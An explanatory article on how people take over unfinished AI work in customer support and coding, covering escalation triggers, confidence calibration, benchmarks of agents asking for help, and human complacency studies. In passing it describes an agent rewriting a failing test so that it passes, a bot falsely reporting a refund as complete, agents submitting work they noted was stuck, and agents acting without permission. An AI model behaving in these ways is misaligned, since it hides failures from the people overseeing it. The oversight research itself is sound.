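# Human takeover of unfinished AI work in customer support and software development

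## What a human fallback is and the links it depends on

A human fallback is an arrangement in which a person finishes a task or repairs the result when an AI system fails or stops partway. Companies that let AI systems answer customers or write software usually have one. The idea predates current AI systems; automated call centres have long let callers dial zero for an operator. The White House's *Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback*, part of an October 2022 policy blueprint, held that the public deserves a fallback whenever an automated system fails or causes harm. It said the fallback should be timely and have enough trained staff, and that the person's decision should take effect and reverse the consequences of the earlier one.

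Two invented cases show what that involves.

A customer returns a $180 coat to an online shop. She had paid $120 by credit card and $60 by gift card. The shop's support bot approves the return and refunds the $120, but the $60 refund fails because the gift card has expired. The bot tries twice more, then sends her back to the start of the returns form, and she asks to talk to a person.

A developer asks a coding agent (an AI system that edits files and runs commands and tests until it judges a software task done) to fix a bug that rounds sales tax incorrectly on invoices. The agent plans to store all amounts in cents instead of dollars. It converts the invoice database and changes four of the seven files that read from it, but then cannot get a test to pass and stops. The developer, who has been at lunch, returns to find the program only partly converted.

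The escalation is the event that brings the person in, which is the customer's request in the refund case and the agent's halt in the invoice case. The handoff is the transfer of the partly done task and any accompanying information, and the takeover is the work the person then does. In both cases, the person has to learn what has already changed. The support worker has to find out that $120 has already gone out before refunding anything, and the developer has to realise that a number no longer has the same meaning in the database and three of the files.

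### Approving, monitoring and taking over

The usual term for these arrangements is "human in the loop", but it is too broad. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace it to several lineages that have since merged. The idea of a person who prevents harm came from aviation, the person who authorises consequential actions from the debate on autonomous weapons, and the person whose feedback trains the model from machine learning. A description of a fallback needs to specify what the person does while a task is under way, and the term does not distinguish between approving, monitoring and taking over.

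An approver is someone whose contribution the process needs before it can produce a decision. If a shop requires a supervisor to sign off on every refund above $100, no such refund goes out without her approval. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) reserves the term "human in the loop" for this position. A monitor, whom the paper describes as "on the loop", can stop or change a process that otherwise runs by default. If the supervisor goes to lunch, every large refund is held up when she is an approver, but none is when she is a monitor. An older scale of automation puts the two arrangements only one level apart, with a computer that acts if the human approves just below one that acts unless the human vetoes in time.

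According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), approval gives the strongest control but is slow and turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high, while monitoring preserves speed but depends on vigilance, which fades. Approvers and monitors also see different things. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error in carrying it out. The developer could have approved "store amounts in cents" in good faith without knowing about the three missing files.

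Taking over differs from vetoing or approving an AI's work because the person has to finish the job. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) models oversight as a loop of monitoring, deciding and intervening, and its examples of an intervention are overriding an output and halting the system. In the invoice case, the system has already halted, and the job is still unfinished.

Developers make the same distinction themselves. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers use coding agents on their own projects, then had them diagram how they supervise. Monitoring, waiting and reviewing were separate stages from "Manual Fix", in which the developer makes the correction by hand. The developers did this when the change was simple, when doing it themselves was faster, or when they expected further prompting to be inefficient. They chose these takeovers,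 and most were small, whereas a fallback has to handle tasks that nobody would have chosen.

A "Level 3" self-driving car drives itself but may ask the user to take over. The CCAM taxonomy's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, describes a user who is qualified, able to operate the vehicle, and receptive both to the car's requests and to "evident" failures. The word "evident" is a big restriction because it leaves out failures the user has no clear sign of. If the support bot had wrongly told the customer that her refund was complete and closed the chat, the shop would have had no reason to call in a support worker, even with a qualified one at her desk.

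### The chain and its formula

For a takeover to rescue a failed task, five things have to go right. Each has a probability:

- *d*: someone or something notices the failure in time to act on it
- *a*: a person is available
- *i*: that person learns enough about the state of the task
- *r*: the damage can still be undone
- *c*: the person is able to make the repair

If the AI fails on a share *f* of its tasks, the share of all tasks that end up unrepaired is

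**f × (1 − d·a·i·r·c)**

Each probability is conditional on the earlier links succeeding, so *a* is the chance that a person is available once someone has noticed the failure, and *c* is the chance of a repair once everything else has gone right. The probabilities can therefore be multiplied even if the links are not independent. However, a figure measured at one link may not hold once another link changes. Suppose the shop learns of failures only from complaints, and its staff fix 90% of those. The 90% is no guide to the failures nobody complained about. If a better alarm also catches those, *c* may drop because they are harder to fix, and *a* may drop because the queue is longer.

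The type of failure affects the first link most. Some failures are visible, as when the test failed, but a silent failure triggers no alarm because the output looks right and the available checks pass. If the agent had rewritten the test so that it passed, the same half-converted program would have looked finished.

Nuclear engineers use a similar calculation. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, breaks a plant crew's response into detection, understanding, decisionmaking, action and coordination between teams, and works out the chance P<sub>c</sub> that one of these goes wrong. It also works out the chance P<sub>t</sub> that time runs out. The response succeeds only if neither happens, so the chance of failure is P = 1 − (1 − P<sub>c</sub>)(1 − P<sub>t</sub>). *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis* (Chang, 2024) explains that the NRC's method gives no credit to an action that crews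 complete after the available time, which is why *d* above includes the words "in time". *Insights from Pilot Testing of the IDHEAS HRA Method* (Liao, 2015) describes an earlier method from the same family, in which the phases run in sequence and reaching a later phase assumes success in the earlier ones. Most of that earlier method's 14 types of crew failure belong to the first phase, working out what state the plant is in.

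*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates payment errors in SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. An AI system flags errors and human reviewers correct them, each with an initial success rate of 80%. When reviewers look only at what the AI flags, 17 jurisdictions reach the target if either rate falls to 60%, and 21 do if either rises to 100%. The two links matter equally because their rates start out equal and are multiplied together. This symmetry comes from the model's assumptions, so it is not evidence about real caseworkers. The simulation also found that perfect flagging of detectable errors did nothing for the types of error that the AI could not detect at all, a result that applies to any fallback.

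The formula simplifies in three ways. It counts a repair as either done or not done, although a support worker might recover $40 of the missing $60. It doesn't account for a person making things worse, for example by refunding the full $180 on top of the $120. It also leaves out false alarms, which take up the same people's time.

### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system fails on 5% of its tasks. People notice 60% of the failures in time, someone is available for 90% of those, and the damage is reversible in 90% of the cases that get that far. Assume that the person always learns enough about the state of the task, and can make the repair 80% of the time. The company then installs a better model that fails on only 2% of tasks. The staff have grown used to the AI being right and now notice 30% of failures. They have also had less practice and can repair 60% of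 the cases that reach them.

| Invented figures | Old model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per 10,000 tasks | 500 | 200 |
| Noticed in time (*d*) | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Person available (*a*) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| State understood (*i*) | 1 | 1 |
| Damage reversible (*r*) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Able to repair (*c*) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Failures repaired | 194 | 29 |
| Failures unrepaired | 306 | 171 |
| Unrepaired, as a share of all tasks | 3.1% | 1.7% |
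| Unrepaired, as a share of failures | 61% | 85% |

With the old model, no link looks bad on its own, yet the fallback rescued 39% of failures. With the better model, it rescues 15%. Customers are still better off overall because failures fell by more than rescues did.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how much damage the remaining failures do. In a count of tasks, a wrong delivery date counts the same as a wrecked database. Total harm is the number of unrepaired failures times the average damage each one does. The better model cuts that number from 306 to 171, a factor of about 1.8, so the company is worse off with it if the average damage per failure becomes more than 1.8 times what it was before.

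This could easily happen if the improvement is mostly in the easy cases. Suppose 50 of the original 500 failures were severe, and the better model still produces all 50. About 31 of them would have gone unrepaired under the old conditions, and about 43 would under the new ones. Severe unrepaired failures rise by 40% while unrepaired failures as a whole fall by 44%, so a manager who tracks only the overall count will see only an improvement. The calculation assumes that the links are equally strong for severe and trivial failures, which may be too pessimistic, because people tend to notice a wrecked database. The severe failures to worry about are the ones that are hard to notice, such as invoices that have been slightly wrong for months.

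The product also can never exceed its smallest factor, which limits what any single improvement can achieve. If *d* is 0.3, a fallback with unlimited staff, perfect notes and brilliant engineers would still miss 70% of failures.

### Bainbridge's argument

The example assumed that *d* and *c* fall as the AI improves. The classic argument for expecting this comes from Bainbridge (1983), who wrote about industrial plants and flight decks. In *Ironies of Automation*, she argued that automation can enlarge the problems with the human operator that it was supposed to remove. Her argument has four main premises.

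She begins with a designer who wants to eliminate the unreliable human. He automates whatever he can work out how to automate and leaves the operator the rest, which may be "an arbitrary collection of tasks". The easy parts tend to be automated first. In the refund case, the bot handles the ordinary returns and the support worker gets the expired gift card.

A human fallback also depends on practice. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and swings back and forth around the target. These skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years watching the plant may handle it like a beginner. Knowledge also depends on practice, because people quickly recall only what they use often, and they learn how a process works by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her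 day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Takeovers make this problem worse because they happen when something has gone wrong and the operator needs more skill than usual.

The operator also needs to know what the process is doing now. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. Someone called in suddenly has not had that time, which is a problem for *i* in the chain above.

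The remaining premise is that people monitor badly. She wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms are therefore needed, but someone still has to notice when an alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log does not ensure that they will notice, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. A deeper problem is that if the company installed the computer because it decides faster and better than the operator, the operator cannot check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they seem acceptable.

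Together, the premises imply that automation gives the operator a job that only someone in continuous control could do well. The most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may therefore need the greatest investment in operator training.

Some of this does not apply to a support desk or a software team. Issuing a refund does not require the delicate timing that controlling valves does. A half-finished bug fix can often wait until tomorrow, and Bainbridge thought that people free of time pressure "can be impressive problem solvers". She also allowed that operators who face frequent alarms get plenty of practice, which would cover a support worker who handles escalated cases all day. The part about knowledge applies best. A developer who has not touched the invoice code for a year is in much the same position as the plant operator. Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument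 to AI agents and cite studies of both missed errors and lost skill.

A loss of skill can also weaken two links at once. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) models the quality of the evidence for spotting an error as a sum, I₀ + N·K + G, where I₀ is the baseline evidence, K is the person's capability at the task, N is the number of inspection steps to which the person applies it, and G is the contribution of an automated checker. The larger the sum, the smaller the chance of missing an error at a given rate of false alarms. While the checker works, a large G can make up for a shrinking K, so detection still appears reliable. When the checker breaks down, the low K weakens *d* just as the same person is needed for *c*.

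Researchers call these weaknesses automation complacency and automation bias, and both lower *d*. Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less closely than its error rate warrants, typically after it has worked well for a while. For example, a complacent supervisor never opens the refund log. Automation bias means accepting the system's output despite contrary evidence, or instead of looking for evidence. A biased supervisor opens the log, sees that its total conflicts with the bot's, and accepts the bot's total anyway.

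The out-of-the-loop problem is that people perform worse when they must take over a process they have been watching rather than running. It affects *i* first, because they have to reconstruct what someone doing the work would already know. Skill decay, the loss of an ability through lack of practice, lowers *c*. Mitchell and colleagues raise a separate danger, that people who learn a task with AI from the start may never acquire the ability. A senior developer whose skills have decayed may get them back with some practice, but a junior who has only ever delegated invoice code to an agent would be learning to write it for the first time, with the database already half converted.

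## How the system decides to call a person

Designers can choose from several triggers for escalating work to a person. Each responds to a different signal and misses different failures.

### Triggers and their blind spots

The simplest method is a fixed topic rule, which returns yes or no based on the wording of a message or the type of action. A shop might send a person every chat containing the word "fraud" and every refund above $500. Such rules cost almost nothing to run and give the same result every time. However, *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) points out that a keyword list misses any wording it does not contain, so the "fraud" rule would miss a customer who writes "I don't recognise this payment". A topic rule also doesn't measure how well the AI is doing. The coat was an ordinary return for an ordinary amount, so no topic rule would have flagged it.

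A customer's request for a person can reveal a failure that every automated check missed. The company then either transfers her at once or has the bot try again first. Relying on such requests misses customers who give up or don't know that anything is wrong, whatever the law says about their right to reach a person. A request can also lead to a transfer when a person has nothing to offer. In a simulated airline chat in *XYEval* (2026), a customer demanded compensation for a flight that had already taken place, and then demanded a supervisor. The agent transferred the customer even though it had access to the policy, and the transfer did not help.

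The AI can also estimate its own chance of being right and escalate when the estimate falls below a set level. Developers can get the estimate by asking the model for a percentage. This method can catch problems nobody thought to write a rule for, but it misses wrong answers that get a high estimate. For example, a bot that has misread the returns policy may give its wrong answer as high an estimate as it usually gives a right one.

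A separate monitoring model reads the conversation or the log of actions and decides whether to call someone. It can look for things that the main model has no reason to report, such as a customer's growing anger. Anger may appear too late to be a useful signal, however. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) found that staff at Alibaba helped much less once a customer was already upset. Monitors can also be inconsistent. According to Mazza and Levi, a language model that applies a whole policy at once may reach different verdicts on different runs, and the variation grows with the number of clauses. Their alternative splits the policy into narrow questions for small models and combines the answers with ordinary code. For "escalate if the customer has reported the same problem three times", a model would decide whether each message reports the problem, and the code would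 count the reports. No monitor can detect what is missing from the record. If the payment system logs a failed refund as successful, both the monitor and the bot will treat it as successful.

Signs of being stuck are easier to measure. *Agentic Metacognition* (Xu, 2025) describes a monitor that hands the task to a person when an agent repeats the same call too often, runs too long or meets a task that is too complex. A coding tool can add a limit on failed tests or spending. The exact limit matters because the support bot tried the gift card three times, and a rule that fires on the fourth identical call would not have helped the customer. These triggers also miss an agent that is working smoothly toward the wrong result, and a spending limit may stop one that is nearly finished.

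Xu's test provides little evidence about whether the design works. The success rate rose from 76% to 84% with the monitor, but handoffs cannot explain the rise, because the monitor made only three in 517 runs and one of those ended in success. The runs also lasted about a ten-thousandth of a second on average, which is too short for a person to have done anything.

### A support design, step by step

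Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-in-the-Loop*, describe a customer-service system in live use that combines several of these triggers. It handles each message as follows:

1. The system loads the stored conversation and trims it to a fixed length.
2. A language model sorts the message into one of seven categories, rewrites it as a search query and can signal that a handoff may be needed.
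3. If the message breaks policy, or the conditions for a handoff are already met, the process ends there. Otherwise the system searches its help articles and, at the same time, checks the customer's details against business rules.
4. A language model reads the results and chooses whether to answer, ask a clarifying question or hand off.
5. Ordinary code keeps count of the clarifying questions and the requests for a person. The model can propose a handoff, but fixed rules based on these counts decide whether it happens.

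The counters prevent the bot from questioning a customer forever, and they prevent one stray word from sending her to a person. They also reset when the subject changes, so a customer who has failed twice to get her refund and then asks about gift cards might have to start again.

Reviewers judged 89.5% of a sample of live sessions correct, compared with 79.0% for the company's older system. Wu and colleagues had not yet fully labelled whether the system chose the right action, so these figures do not show how accurate its handoffs are.

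### The threshold rule

A trigger based on confidence needs a cut-off, and the best cut-off depends on how much loss an error causes and how likely a person is to fix it. Let *p* be the chance that the AI is wrong, *L* the loss from an uncorrected error, *q* the chance that the person fixes the error, and *h* the cost of human handling.

If the AI goes ahead alone, the expected loss is *pL*. If it escalates, the company pays *h* for certain and still loses *L* whenever the AI was wrong and the person fails to fix it, which comes to *h* + *p*(1 − *q*)*L*. Escalation is cheaper when

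*h* + *p*(1 − *q*)*L* < *pL*, which simplifies to **p·q·L > h**

The threshold is therefore *p* = *h*/(*qL*). Suppose a wrong refund costs the shop $60, a support worker's time costs $6, and she fixes 80% of the errors that reach her. The shop should escalate when the chance of an error is above 6/48, or 12.5%. If she fixes only 40%, the threshold doubles to 25%. If she fixes 10% or fewer, escalation is never worth the money.

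In terms of the earlier chain, *q* is the product *a·i·r·c*, so weakening a later link raises the threshold. By this arithmetic, a company whose staff are losing their skills should call on them less often, which would leave them with even less practice.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves a version of the rule in which the person always fixes the error (*q* = 1). It shows that only one threshold minimises expected cost if the AI's estimate of *p* is accurate.

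The threshold also falls quickly as the cost of an error rises. If an error would cost $6,000 instead of $60, the shop should escalate at a 0.125% chance of error. An agent's confidence is unlikely to be accurate to a tenth of a percentage point, which is a good reason to use fixed topic rules where a mistake would be very expensive.

The rule leaves out at least three things:

- **Delay.** If a wait costs the shop $3 in lost goodwill, that adds to *h*, and the threshold rises from 12.5% to about 19%. Some errors also grow while they wait. An invoice program that is half-converted keeps producing wrong invoices.
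- **New errors.** The person may spoil a case that the AI had right. If she does this 2% of the time, at the same $60 loss, the threshold rises to 14.6%.
- **Limited staff.** The rule treats each case separately. If 80 cases a day pass the threshold and the staff can handle 50, the shop has to choose. If every case takes equally long, it should pick the 50 with the highest *p·q·L*.

### Calibration

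The rule needs a value for *p*, and the obvious source is the AI's own confidence estimate. Such an estimate is calibrated if it matches the AI's accuracy, so that the AI is right in 90% of the cases where it reports 90% confidence. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) writes this as Pr(*Y* = 1 | *c* = *p*) = *p*, where *Y* is 1 for a correct answer, *c* is the stated confidence and *p* is now the chance of being right.

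Without calibration, the rule sends the wrong cases to people. If the shop's bot understates its chance of error by 10 percentage points, it estimates a real 20% chance as 10%. It then keeps the case at an expected cost of $12, when escalating would have cost $8.40. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost rises with the size of such a bias in either direction, since an underconfident AI also adds cost by wasting people's time.

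Besides being calibrated, the confidence score has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A bot that is right 95% of the time and reports 95% confidence in every case is perfectly calibrated, but its score doesn't distinguish the 5% of cases it gets wrong from the rest. Under the 12.5% threshold, it would never escalate a case.

Coding agents have overestimated how often they succeed, and their estimates have barely distinguished successes from failures. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult software tasks, then asked the same models to review the finished code and estimate the chance that it worked. GPT-5.2-Codex predicted 73% success on average and achieved 35%, Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% and achieved 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% and achieved 27%. When a successful task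 and a failed one were picked at random, the successful one had the higher estimate only 51% to 58% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% expected by chance.

Confidence estimates made during the work were no more useful. Claude's average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through a task to 17% at the three-quarter mark, but it fell by similar amounts on tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed. A system that called a developer whenever confidence dropped would have interrupted successful runs about as often as failing ones. Newer versions of all three models have since been released, so the exact figures are out of date.

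A company can correct the scores by comparing past confidence with past results. In the same study, this cut GPT's average gap between confidence and accuracy from 42 percentage points to 1. But it cannot improve how well the scores rank tasks by likelihood of success. Since GPT's ranking was close to random, most of its corrected scores would probably be near 35%, and a rule that calls a person when the estimated chance of error exceeds 12.5% would send almost every task to a person. Telling the reviewing model to look for bugs was more promising. The share of failed tasks that it rated at 70% or higher fell from 72% to 45%. For Gemini and Claude, confidence fell more on failures than on successes, although the sample was too small to be sure of that difference.

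*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found consistent overconfidence but is more positive about the scores, treating them as useful for ranking cases. They must be recalibrated before they can be used as probabilities. The quality of the ranking seems to depend on the task, so a company would have to check it on its own cases.

### How well agents judge when to ask

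An agent can also decide for itself to ask someone, without reporting a number. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested this with 300 software and database tasks. They took tasks that leading models could mostly solve and removed, blurred or contradicted three to five essential pieces of information in each. Most of the gaps came to light only once the agent had started work. The agent could put questions to a simulated colleague, who gave the missing information if the question addressed a gap and otherwise replied "irrelevant question". These were the results on the software tasks, where "solved" means that at least one of three attempts succeeded:

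| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

The agents missed most of the gaps and asked many needless questions. Nearly three quarters of Claude's questions were irrelevant. The agents look worse at solving tasks than at asking about gaps because solving a task requires filling every gap. If gaps were independent, an agent that caught 80% of them would catch all four in a four-gap task only about 41% of the time. In 45% of one category of Claude's failures, the agent wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

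Newer models do much better. In early December 2026, the ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.67, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.33 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 38.33. Scale Labs does not label the score, so these numbers can be compared with each other but not with the table above.

The software around the model also matters. In *HiL-Dynamics* (2026), Trinh, Luu and colleagues ran the same kind of task in commercial coding tools, then rewrote the instructions about asking questions. The share of tasks solved rose from 7% to 53% in Codex, but only from 3% to 15% in Claude Code. Codex improved when told that it must ask, while Claude Code improved more when the instructions no longer let it skip a question on the grounds that the answer might be in the code.

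These tests measure questions about missing facts, but an agent may also need permission even when it has all the facts. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models 156 short scenarios, such as deciding whether to delete a file permanently when the user had asked for a tidy-up. Three computer-science students supplied the reference answers. The models chose to act in 20% to 59% of the cases where most of the students would have held back, and held back in 19% to 29% of the cases where most of the students would have acted. The students often disagreed with each other, so some of the models' apparent errors are matters of opinion.

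The same work also found, without relying on the students, that every model asked the user less often when it carried out a task with tools than when it only judged a proposed action. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%, even though it could always ask. A company that tests its agent by asking "should you check with someone here?" may therefore overestimate how often the agent will check during real tasks. When Pochampally gave three of the models explicit written rules, they made the right choice at least 97% of the time, and their few errors were all needless questions. A company that knows which actions it wants a person to approve should put them in written rules.

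In customer support, *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports better results for an agent that questions customers and routes them. More than 90% of its handoffs were correct, and it handed off more than 90% of the cases that needed a handoff. Deciding when to hand off should be easier for an agent with one narrow routing job than for a coding agent, which can meet a gap anywhere in a program.

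A live test in *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) suggests that support assistants can offer to connect users to a person far too often. About 1,300 users had the existing assistant and about 1,300 had a new one. These offers fell from 9.6% of replies with the existing assistant to 2.5% with the new one, but the rate of actual handoffs barely changed, from 8.6% to 8.2%. Most of the offers that disappeared had apparently not been leading to handoffs. The steady rate does not prove that the right customers reached a person, because the new assistant could have handed off different customers.

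### Learning to defer

The threshold rule takes the AI's error rate as given and adds a cut-off afterwards. Learning to defer trains a model to make the choice between itself and a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trace the idea to Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020). In the standard formulation, a predictor and a second function, *r*, learn together. For each case *x*, *r*(*x*) is 0 if the AI keeps the case and 1 if it goes to a person, and training minimises the average of

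(1 − *r*(*x*)) × (loss if the AI decides) + *r*(*x*) × (loss if the person decides)

The loss for deferring to a person can include the cost of that person's time. If that cost is zero and all errors are equally bad, the best policy is to defer whenever the person is more likely than the AI to be right. Suppose the bot gets 30% of cases about expired gift cards wrong and the support staff get 40% wrong. A rule based only on the bot's confidence would escalate these cases, while a model that has learned to defer would leave them with the bot. The AI can also leave the cases that people handle well to them and concentrate on the rest. The company needs data on how its staff would have decided the same cases, and those decisions change when the staff change.

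Researchers have recently trained language models to decide when to ask a person, but without accounting for the person's mistakes. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward of 0.3 for each question that addressed a gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a final reward for the share of gaps found. It put its questions to a simulated colleague who always knew the answer. On new tasks, the model asked better questions and solved a larger share, and training on database tasks also helped with software tasks.

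DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight untrained models on predictions about loans, hotel bookings, online comments and films, and the models differed widely in how readily they escalated. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when its stated accuracy was 53%, while GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. A company that swaps one model for another could therefore change its escalation rate without changing its rules. After training on worked examples of the cost calculation, a small model made the right choice almost every time, including on a type of task it had not seen. But the researchers gave it the accuracy figure in each case. When they removed that figure, the model made one up, and its score fell to about 84%. It had learned the arithmetic of the threshold rule but not how to estimate *p*.

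### Every step, at milestones or only on risk

A coding agent may take dozens of actions in one task, so its designers also have to decide how often to interrupt the developer. For *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 21 software engineers, nearly all with at least eight years' experience. Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. The paper does not break down the other eight responses. The survey covers the preferences of a small, experienced group and does not show which approach catches errors.

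In the invoice case, asking at every step would have shown the developer the database conversion, but only among many harmless file reads. People who face constant requests tend to approve them out of habit. A milestone check after the planning stage would have shown her "store amounts in cents", which sounds fine. A check before the conversion would have been more useful, because nothing would have changed yet. A risk trigger could have fired at that point, but only if its designers had counted a database conversion as risky. Milestones are probably the safer default when nobody can list the risks in advance, and they can be combined with risk triggers.

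Shukla and colleagues built a coding agent, also called Hedwig, that does this and adjusts to the developer. When the agent proposes an action, the software first checks it against hard constraints, such as "never write to this folder", which the model cannot override. A small statistical model then scores the action on 13 features, including the size of the change, how much of the program it affects, whether it touches security, and how often the developer has approved or refused similar changes. In the demonstration, an action that scored above 0.90 went ahead without notifying the developer. One between 0.20 and 0.90 went ahead but appeared in a summary for the developer to review later, and one below 0.20 stopped the agent until the developer answered. Plans that affect several files can trigger a separate check-in, and the agent can also choose to ask. Each answer from the developer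 updates the scoring.

The evaluation was a single run of two small tasks with simulated developers. For a cautious developer, another AI model judged that 4 of 11 changes needed a check-in. Hedwig asked about all four and two others. Claude Code, with the developer's preferences in a written instruction file, asked about two and missed two changes that the file required it to raise. For a permissive developer, who needed no check-ins, Hedwig asked four times and Claude Code never did. Hedwig had also learned from 20 simulated decisions beforehand, so the comparison was uneven.

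The scoring does not yet consider whether a change can be undone, which matters a great deal for a database conversion. It also counts the model's own confidence in favour of going ahead, despite the evidence that such confidence is unreliable. In a separate exercise, training increased the weight given to confidence for all three simulated developers. Because the system learns from approvals, a developer who clicks "yes" without looking would teach it to ask her less often.

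## Why people miss failures they are supposed to catch

When a developer approves an agent's actions without reading them, her past experience usually supports the decision. The last fifty actions were harmless, reading each one would have taken time, and she had other work to do.

Even if she tried harder, she would run into the limits on attention that Bainbridge described. Sharpe (2025) argues in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* that people cannot sustain perfect attention, even in theory.

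Checking also takes effort, so people weigh that effort against the loss it might prevent. Let *p* be the chance that the AI's work is wrong, *s* the chance that a check finds the error, *L* the loss from a missed error and *k* the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile when **p·s·L > k**, which has the same form as the threshold rule for escalation. Suppose that reading a code change costs $10 of a developer's time and finds 70% of errors, and that a missed error costs $500. The developer should read the change if the chance of an error is above about 2.9%.

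Each success lowers her estimate of the chance of an error. If she starts by treating every error rate as equally likely, her estimate for the next task should be 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* successes in a row. After 34 successes, the check no longer looks worth $10.

A silent failure looks like a success. If a developer judges an agent by whether its program runs, she counts a program that puts the wrong tax on an invoice as a success. Once she stops checking, she finds no more silent failures, so her estimate of how often they happen keeps falling regardless of how often they actually do.

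*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports similar accounts from 12 regular users of AI. One checked the system's work at first, then decided it was doing a good job and could be left alone. Another read little of what an agent did "unless it is not working".

### The complacency experiments

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency about automation makes people miss failures. Forty people took part in two experiments on a simple flight simulator. An earlier report from the same group, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes the design in detail, as used with 24 adults.

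Each person did three jobs at once. They kept a drifting target centred with a joystick, moved fuel between tanks, and supervised an automated system that monitored four gauges. Sixteen times in every ten-minute block, one of the gauges went out of range. Usually the automation caught this, lit a red warning light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When the automation missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice and press a key. The gauge then went back to normal by itself, and nothing showed people that they had missed a fault.

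For one group, the automation's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block for some people and 9 for others. For a second group, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. The groups performed about equally well in the first block, but in all 11 later blocks the people with variable automation noticed significantly more of the faults it had missed. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. When the researchers switched the automation off entirely for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but still did not catch up.

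When watching the gauges was their only job, participants in the simulator study detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability was constant. They missed failures when they had other work to do and nothing in the automation's behavior prompted them to check it. A support supervisor with her own queue of customers is in the same position. However, the simulator's automation failed at least twice every ten minutes, far more often than most companies would tolerate, so the study's detection rates do not apply to the workplace.

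Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, connected these findings with research on automation bias, which psychologists had mostly studied separately. Research on automation bias distinguishes omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm, from commission errors, in which a person follows the system's wrong advice.

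The review argued that automation complacency and automation bias overlap because attention is central to both. Some people follow wrong advice because they never looked at the evidence against it, and others because they looked at it without taking it in. The review found both phenomena in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. It also described a feedback loop in which each skipped check that does no visible harm makes the next one easier to skip.

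### Silent defects in agent-written code

In their main experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people six short Python tasks each, in two rounds of three. In each round, a coding agent wrote one correct solution, one with a silent defect that passed the supplied checks, and one with a visible failure that the checks reported. The researchers varied the order between participants. Participants could not submit a task until the checks passed, but the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

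In one task, the agent had to total a member's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or trying a sensible test with a cancelled charge might not reveal the error. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the study had a usable result, or 39%. The researchers traced how far they got on each task:

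| Stage reached on tasks with a silent defect | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 33 | 32 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed the defect, including one per round by another route | 10 | 18 |

Almost everyone checked something, so laziness is a poor explanation for the missed defects. In 23 cases the extra checking was generic, such as asking the agent to "check" its own code. In five others, participants had evidence of the defect on their screens but did not understand it, which is the error Parasuraman and Manzey had described in people who look at contrary evidence without taking it in. Participants noticed 32 of the 71 defects and fixed 28 of those 32, so they failed much more often at noticing defects than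 at fixing the ones they noticed.

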